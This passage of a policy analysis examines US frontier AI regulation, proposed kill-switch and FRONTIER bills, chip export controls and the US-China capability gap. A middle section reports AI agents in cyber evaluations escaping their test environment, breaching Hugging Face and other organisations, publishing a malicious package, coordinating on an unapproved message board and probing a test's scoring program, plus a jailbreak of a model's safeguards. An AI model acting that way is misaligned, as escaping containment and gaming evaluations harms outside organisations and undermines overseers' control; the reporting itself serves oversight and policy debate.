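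The risk of misuse is different because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough and complies with harmful requests, even if better ones exist. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it access and directed it to, though the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but the companies that run them can filter requests and ban users. A criminal group without special access may well find the weaker but more compliant model more useful.

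The time gap is also short. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. If that pattern holds, an ability that an American lab keeps behind filters will be free to download a few months later. Denying China chips could lengthen that gap, but it can't take back a model that has already been released.

For conflict between states, a lab's carelessness matters less than what its government does with the models. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. The Future of Life Institute says American companies have also moved toward military use, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversing earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. Fearing Chinese military AI more than American military AI is a judgement about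 the two governments, which jailbreak tests can't confirm or refute.

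## What danger from US labs does light regulation leave unchecked?

American labs build most of the strongest AI systems, so they are usually the first to learn what more capable systems can do. If chip controls work, that will stay true for longer. Critics conclude that the current policy places the newest and least understood dangers inside American companies, and that light regulation lets those companies decide alone how to handle them.

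Being first is risky because the leading lab has to design its tests and safeguards before anyone has seen what the new system does. A lab that follows months behind can learn from the leader's accidents and copy its safeguards. The risk also begins well before release. After training a model, a lab tests it and uses it inside the company, often giving it tools and access to other computers. A rule about what the lab may sell doesn't cover that period.

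Some lab has to build the first dangerous AI system, and if American labs are more careful, as the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest, it is better for one of them to be first. The risk that an American lab builds one first is therefore no reason to sell China more chips. But if an American lab is going to build the first dangerous system, its caution matters more than any other lab's.

### Break-ins by American AI agents

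In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and code, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased one had caused the incident, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", in its words, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes. It had told the models to hack inside a closed test environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face.

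METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were trying more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers.

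That is a small loss of control, because the agents acted against their developer's intentions and the barriers meant to contain them failed. Monitoring was also slow. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A lab would rely on the same kinds of barriers and monitoring to contain a much more dangerous model.

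The case is weaker evidence about AI systems' goals. People had instructed these models to attack things, which makes an attack far more likely than in ordinary use, and an agent trying to raise its test score is very different from one that seeks power. OpenAI could also contain the agents once it knew about them, which would be impossible in a catastrophic loss of control.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Because people had set up the tests incorrectly, the breaches are weaker evidence than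 the OpenAI case that AI systems can defeat good barriers, but stronger evidence of carelessness, at the company with the best safety grade in the industry. Some of the evaluations were about three months old when the public learned of the breaches.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, and the case adds little evidence about how much harm such agents could do. But it suggests that the July intrusion was not an isolated event.

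OpenAI rates its models under an internal rulebook called the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber ability, the highest level in the framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI may be right that its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the scale, judged the safeguards and picked the release date, and no law required it to get anyone else's agreement.

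We cannot tell from these cases how American labs compare with Chinese ones, because labs that run demanding cyber tests will have test accidents that labs without such tests will not. These tests reached outside organisations that had never agreed to take part, which is a problem even if, as defenders of light regulation can fairly argue, tests are the right place to discover such behaviour.

### What binds the labs in December 2026

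Six arrangements apply to American frontier labs as such.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What it asks for | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Registration from November 2026, the rest from January 2027 |
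| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Closely related transparency duties | Passed in 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Once agencies have set up the scheme |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | September 2026 |
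| CAISI testing | Developers that agree to it | Access to models for evaluation | Already running |

The first three are laws, and the others are voluntary. None of the six gives an official the power to stop a training run or block a release. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, describes them as transparency legislation, meant to show the public and researchers what the labs are doing.

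California's reporting rules provide less information than one might expect. The statute, as published on the legal database CounselStack, defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers can send that office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it unless it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer.

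The executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", dates from 2 June (Khan, 2026, Institute for Security and Technology). Partners who get early access are supposed to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. But the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer could therefore release a model on day 31 even if a government tester had found something alarming on day 20.

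Washington did use its export powers to take two American models off the market that same month. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, so a model for general use could find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Roll Call reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls before the end of June.

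So the export system can quickly restrain American labs, but it is poorly suited to safety because it restricts access by nationality. A company that could verify its customers' nationality would have kept serving Americans, and the controls would not have stopped it from training a stronger model or running one with American staff. The Commerce Department also acted only after outsiders had found the problem in a model that was already on sale.

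### Two bills and an unreleased model

Congress has come closest to a general safety law for frontier labs with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill sorts developers by size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire a government-licensed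 verification organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

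The standard for adequate precautions is looser than those powers suggest. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model expected to yield cures for several diseases could pass with a risk that nobody would accept in an airliner. The bill's requirements would also take effect slowly. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish frameworks and arrange audits, and very large ones would have a year after Commerce first licensed a verifier with the capacity to assess them. Since Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, a bill that became law in January 2027 might not produce a full assessment of the biggest labs until the second half of 2028. By then, the critical period that Amodei expects may already have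 begun.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if no harm results, and unlike the bill's clause on deception, this provision has no exception for tests. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a non-lawyer, it covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the intrusion once it had good reason to believe that its agents were responsible. After the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, wanted to add explicit language on containment, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

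The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) responds directly to the intrusion but may not cover it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

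The difficulty is in the bill's definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

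The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so OpenAI's critics could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to litigate the phrase.

The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model is not covered before its release or during the year it comes out. DHS could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule. But DHS has no such authority over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for tests. The bill's emergency power applies only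 after an incident has occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on an imminent risk.

A third proposal, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a new model for 30 days before release, or 60 with an extension. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. The review would start too late to prevent an agent from escaping during the developer's own tests.

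All of these may change soon. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by the start of December. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalls that President Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. However, she counts AI among the few areas with support in both parties.

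### Can labs, courts and states manage without Congress?

Defenders of light regulation reply that labs have good reasons to police themselves, and that courts and states will deal with the ones that don't. An AI company whose agents break into other firms loses customers and invites investigations. The labs made these incidents public, OpenAI let METR investigate the biggest one, and some labs voluntarily paused work in 2026.

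Disclosure after the fact is useful, but self-policing requires a lab to know what its systems are doing, and in July OpenAI went a week without knowing. The labs do not claim that policing themselves is enough. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that, as Khan describes it, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

Amodei goes further. He once favoured transparency rules because nobody could tell which risks would matter, so stricter laws would probably have targeted the wrong ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Third parties would test the models for risks of cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Even this proposal mostly covers deployment. Its rules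 on weight security and incident reporting would apply to unreleased models, but the power to block releases would not stop a lab from running such a model on its own computers.

Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes through negligence, and that threat should make it more careful. This works best when the company can afford the damages. A pandemic that killed millions of people would cost more than any lab is worth, so a lab that considered only its own finances would ignore any damage beyond what would bankrupt it. To win compensation, victims would also have to survive and trace the harm to a particular model.

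Current law also fits runaway agents badly. Computer-crime statutes generally require intent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring notes that members of Congress have proposed at least two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers. The FRONTIER Act would protect the verification organisations from all lawsuits over a catastrophe except claims for death or serious injury in which the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job. But a careless verifier could lose its licence and still have little to fear from the courts.

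State law is the stronger part of the reply because it already exists and state officials can enforce it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and that the industry complains they create a fragmented system. But very few of these laws concern catastrophic risk.

The federal government has also spent a year trying to reduce the number of state AI laws. The December 2025 order (Executive Order 14365) set up the task force against these laws and cut off states with "onerous" ones from certain leftover federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado had replaced that act with a weaker one, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department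 sued. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports all this and that EPIC, a privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

A Utah case shows that White House pressure can stop a state bill without any ruling. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

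Congress could weaken state protection as well. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft behind the bill turned the floor under state AI law into a federal ceiling. Trahan's November outline would instead let stronger state laws stand.

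Employees are often the only people who can see what an unreleased model is doing, so whistleblower protections matter. The June draft included them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none, and Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has sat in committee since May 2025. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks. If an employee warned the state that a model under test was dangerous, the law would let officials fine the developer for breaking its own safety framework or for filing a late or false report, but the test could continue.

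## Does denying chips lengthen the US lead?

The case for the current policy also assumes that Chinese models fall further behind when Chinese developers get fewer chips. The United States is far ahead in compute but only months ahead in model capability. Critics of the controls cite the short gap as proof that denial doesn't work, and supporters blame it on leaks. The gap is short partly because of how compute turns into capability.

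### Eleven times the compute, months ahead

Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an estimate, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The percentage would halve even if Huawei's output stayed the same, as long as Nvidia's doubled. These figures compare only the two companies' yearly production. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle in or rent.

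A second estimate in the same paper counts all the compute each country can use. By this estimate, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions, so the ratio in 2026 is probably lower.

The capability gap is much smaller. In CAISI's comparisons, it was about eight months for DeepSeek V4 and four months for GLM-5.2's cyber ability. Both comparisons were made before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the gap may have widened since. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything a lab has not released.

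Capability rises with compute, but each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. A lab with an eleventh of its rival's compute can therefore match the rival's current capability once its own compute has grown elevenfold. How long that takes depends on how fast effective compute grows, meaning the number of chips multiplied by improvements in how labs use them. If the compute ratio is R and both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lag in months is 12 × log(R) / log(g). The two growth rates below are illustrative.

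| Compute ratio | Lag if effective compute grows 5× a year | Lag if it grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 to 1 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 11 to 1 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 25 to 1 | 24 months | 17 months |
| 100 to 1 | 34 months | 24 months |

Each doubling of the US compute advantage adds four or five months to its lead. With tenfold annual growth, an 11-to-1 advantage gives a lead of about a year, the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range in Anthropic's good scenario. Reaching 24 months through compute alone would take a 100-to-1 advantage.

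Even so, the measured gap is shorter than the 11 to 1 compute ratio would suggest. One reason could be that each lab has only part of its country's compute. If a leading American lab had a tenth of US compute and a leading Chinese lab had a quarter of China's (both shares are invented), the American lab would have 4.4 times as much, a lead of about eight months if compute grows tenfold a year. Models released in mid-2026 also ran on chips installed earlier, so if the compute gap is widening, as Anthropic believes, the capability gap should widen too, after a delay. Chinese labs also get some of their capability from American chips and models that the controls are supposed to keep from them.

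### Smuggled chips and licensed ones

Smugglers typically buy restricted chips through a company in a third country, then ship them to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 to $50,000, that would be roughly 50,000 to 60,000 chips. This is a large number for one case, but no court has tested the charges.

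The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has prompted Congress to act. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Lau and colleagues recount the rest from New York Times reporting. US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the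 Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026.

Ten days later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy.

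A chip seller has a strong incentive to play down smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how much. The Megaspeed case also took about a year to go from the Justice Department to the blacklist, and a lab can train several models in that time.

Licensed sales could have given China more chips than any smuggling that prosecutors have charged. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, around 15 times the quantity in the Supermicro case, but none had shipped. In August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. So the H200 sales can't explain why Chinese models were only months behind in mid-2026. They would matter if deliveries began on a large scale, and the administration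 has a financial interest in that because it cleared the sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

### Rented chips and the rule of 16 November

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to The National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips after Washington tightened its controls, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

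If a quarter of Chinese compute is rented, losing that quarter would increase the American advantage by a third, for example from 9:1 to 12:1. At the growth rates in the table, that would add about two months to China's lag.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule meant to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain how the rule works, including the steps a company must take to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre.

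1. **Find out who will use the chips.** The exporter must collect records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about any forbidden use.

2. **Look for restricted customers.** These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Renting through an intermediary counts too. So does renting by a company elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese one.

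3. **Add up the compute those customers get.** The limit is 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance", or aggregate TPP. TPP is the performance score from the January rule, and the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Sites connected so that they work as one pool count as one data centre.

4. **Apply for a licence if the total is above the limit.** BIS reviews each application case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

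If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies after its chips are installed, its operator still needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The threshold is low compared with what a frontier model needs. At a third of their peak speed, 750 H200s would take almost 13 years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese lab could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres to run models or generate training data. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

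Shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the threshold, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. BIS also considers how good each country's own export controls are. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that need a licence for any buyer, up from about 40.

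The rule's weak point is its case-by-case review standard. Under the same standard, Commerce approved the 880,000 chips for China within four months. Legal 500 takes "case-by-case" to mean that BIS will be open to issuing licences, and notes that the rule doesn't specify what officials should weigh or what happens to a data centre that applies and has no licence after 90 days. A strict administration could use the rule to end large rentals, while a permissive one could let most of them continue with better documentation.

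Recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt if the rented chips do nothing else and someone files a report with BIS. But a Chinese company with a big shopping or video app could move its recommendations to rented chips in Malaysia and use the chips this frees at home to train models, which the exemption doesn't cover.

BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. BIS now says that some large rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based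 in China. On that reading, a foreign data centre broke the rules if its main user was a Chinese company. Data centre owners who relied on the old advice have good grounds to object.

Some officials may also have doubted the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS will decide on the licences.

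### Copying models and stealing them

Distillation gets around chip controls because the American lab has already paid for most of the compute. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models at scale, and they also use those models as research assistants. They still need chips for their own training, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation harder.

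The White House has issued a memo on the practice, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. OpenAI and Google have also condemned it. Both companies lose business to the models they are complaining about, but sources on the Chinese side also describe labs using it. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation a "back door" the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who describes it as a shortcut.

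None of this measures how much distillation shortens the lag. If it helps a Chinese lab as much as doubling its compute would, the lag would shrink by four or five months. Distillation can't put that lab ahead, because nobody can copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. It also requires access to the model being copied. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, outsiders had very little to copy, so a lab that withholds a dangerous model also protects its lead in that model.

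Theft is rarer and much worse. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief who copies them has the finished model without training it. The US advantage in compute doesn't prevent this, but it does limit what the thief can do next, because running a model also takes chips. A country with an eleventh of the compute can run about an eleventh as many copies. A few copies might be enough for a cyber attack, but automating a research programme would take far more, so a shortage of chips would hinder it.

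Export rules are a poor defence against theft because spies stealing model weights won't apply for a licence. The November rule formally removed a Biden-era licence requirement for exporting weights, but Washington had never enforced it. Preventing theft depends on the labs' security, which the federal government could require through domestic regulation.

### What Congress may put in the defence bill

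The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, and lawmakers often attach other measures to it because presidents rarely veto it. On 3 December 2026, Congress was still deciding which chip provisions to include in the final version. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Senate text included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks had added in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). After the Megaspeed revelations, lawmakers circulated revised language from several other bills.

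| Bill | Leak it addresses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Licensed sales | Let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China; the newest draft bans the best chips outright |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Make chipmakers track where advanced chips are and report suspected diversion |
| Remote Access Security Act | Rented chips | Give Commerce clear authority over remote access |
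| MATCH Act | China's own chips | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would change the most, because it is hard to base plans on a lead that depends on one department's current policy. Nvidia already requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology, ahead of the Chip Security Act.

Congress looks more likely to pass chip restrictions than it did in 2025. That year the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, was dropped from the final defence bill after Jensen Huang met President Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Now the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support chip restrictions, and the Senate majority leader has called new limits highly probable. Brendan Steinhauser, whose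 advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, campaigns on the issue, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

### Does denial build up Huawei?

Opponents of the controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, and the revenue pays for Huawei's next chip while its customers' engineers find the faults in the current one. Jensen Huang made this argument to House members on 1 December, and The Business Times considers it the strongest one that survived the scandal. He would profit from sales to China, but the mechanism is plausible because chip companies do get better by selling chips.

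There is some evidence that Chinese labs are moving to domestic chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Software matters as much as hardware, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Each lab that gets a big training run working on Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. A post is weaker evidence than a court filing, but if he's right, DeepSeek still prefers Nvidia chips when it can get them.

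Anthropic replies that China's chip industry remains stuck despite years of state money. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they can't mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. But that executive wants the chips, and so has as much reason to say this as Huang has to say the opposite.

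The projection that Huawei's output will fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's is better evidence. It suggests that protection from competition hasn't closed the gap, but it doesn't show whether Huawei would be smaller still if Nvidia were selling freely in China. Denial might raise Huawei's output and still leave China with much less compute overall, so both sides could be right. If the controls had doubled Huawei's production, China would have gained the equivalent of 2% of Nvidia's 2026 output. The January rule alone would have let China buy up to half as many of an approved chip as American customers did.

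Lifting the controls might not take away Huawei's protected market either, given how Beijing responded to the H200.

A similar argument is that labs short of chips learn to do more with each one. Anthropic answers that finding better methods takes experiments, which require compute, and that efficiency multiplies compute without replacing it. If only Chinese labs knew a method that doubled what a chip can do, their lag would shrink by four or five months. Once American labs copied the method from a published paper or an open-weight model, they could apply it to many more chips, and the old gap would return.

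The weight of the self-sufficiency argument depends mostly on timing. Export controls reduce China's chip supply now, while Amodei guesses that a stronger Chinese chip industry is 10 to 15 years away. If the most dangerous period comes around 2028, Huawei's gains will come too late to matter much. If it comes in the late 2030s, the United States may have traded a modest lead in the 2020s for a rival that export controls can no longer slow down.

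### What the gap would be without controls

American labs would probably be ahead even without the chip controls because they have more money, so their lead of several months may not be a result of the controls. Anthropic itself says Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they need.

To measure the effect of denying chips, one would have to compare the actual gap with the gap if Chinese companies could buy any chip they could pay for. Chinese labs would then own more American chips, within the limits of their budgets and Beijing's tolerance for foreign suppliers. American labs might own fewer, because manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips for everyone and Chinese buyers would be competing for them. Huawei would probably sell less. Distillation would continue as before, or perhaps decline, because a lab with plenty of chips has less need of it.

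The answer is very sensitive to how much compute Chinese labs would have had without controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose that with controls American labs have 11 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If Chinese labs would otherwise have had a quarter of American compute, the controls add about five months to the US lead. If they could only have afforded an eighth, the controls add less than two months.

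The November rule is closer to an experiment than most policy changes because it affects labs that rent a lot of compute abroad and largely spares those that don't. Existing data centres will need licences after 17 February 2027. If BIS refuses most of these licences, Alibaba and ByteDance should fall behind Chinese rivals that rely on chips at home. If compute grows tenfold a year, a lab that loses half of its compute would slip by about four months, which evaluators could plausibly detect. The effect on China as a whole would be closer to two months and would probably be harder to detect, because CAISI's estimates of the gap already range from four to eight months depending on the model and the skill tested.

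## Would stricter domestic rules use up the lead?

If chip controls add two to five months to the American lead, rules for American labs cancel that gain only if they delay the labs by about as long. People who oppose such rules because of China rarely estimate the delay. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried in 2025 and put the cost at 1–2% of a training run.

### How Alexander gets to 2%

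Alexander says the US has about ten times as much total compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then estimates what the main safety bills of the time would cost. These bills would require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

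METR and another nonprofit, Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guesses their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a lab would spend $25 million, since companies pay better. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next. With that 2% added, an American lab that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

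Selling chips to China would shrink the lead far more than stricter domestic rules would. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress calculation that one sale then under discussion would cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who warn about losing to China, also supported selling it the chips.

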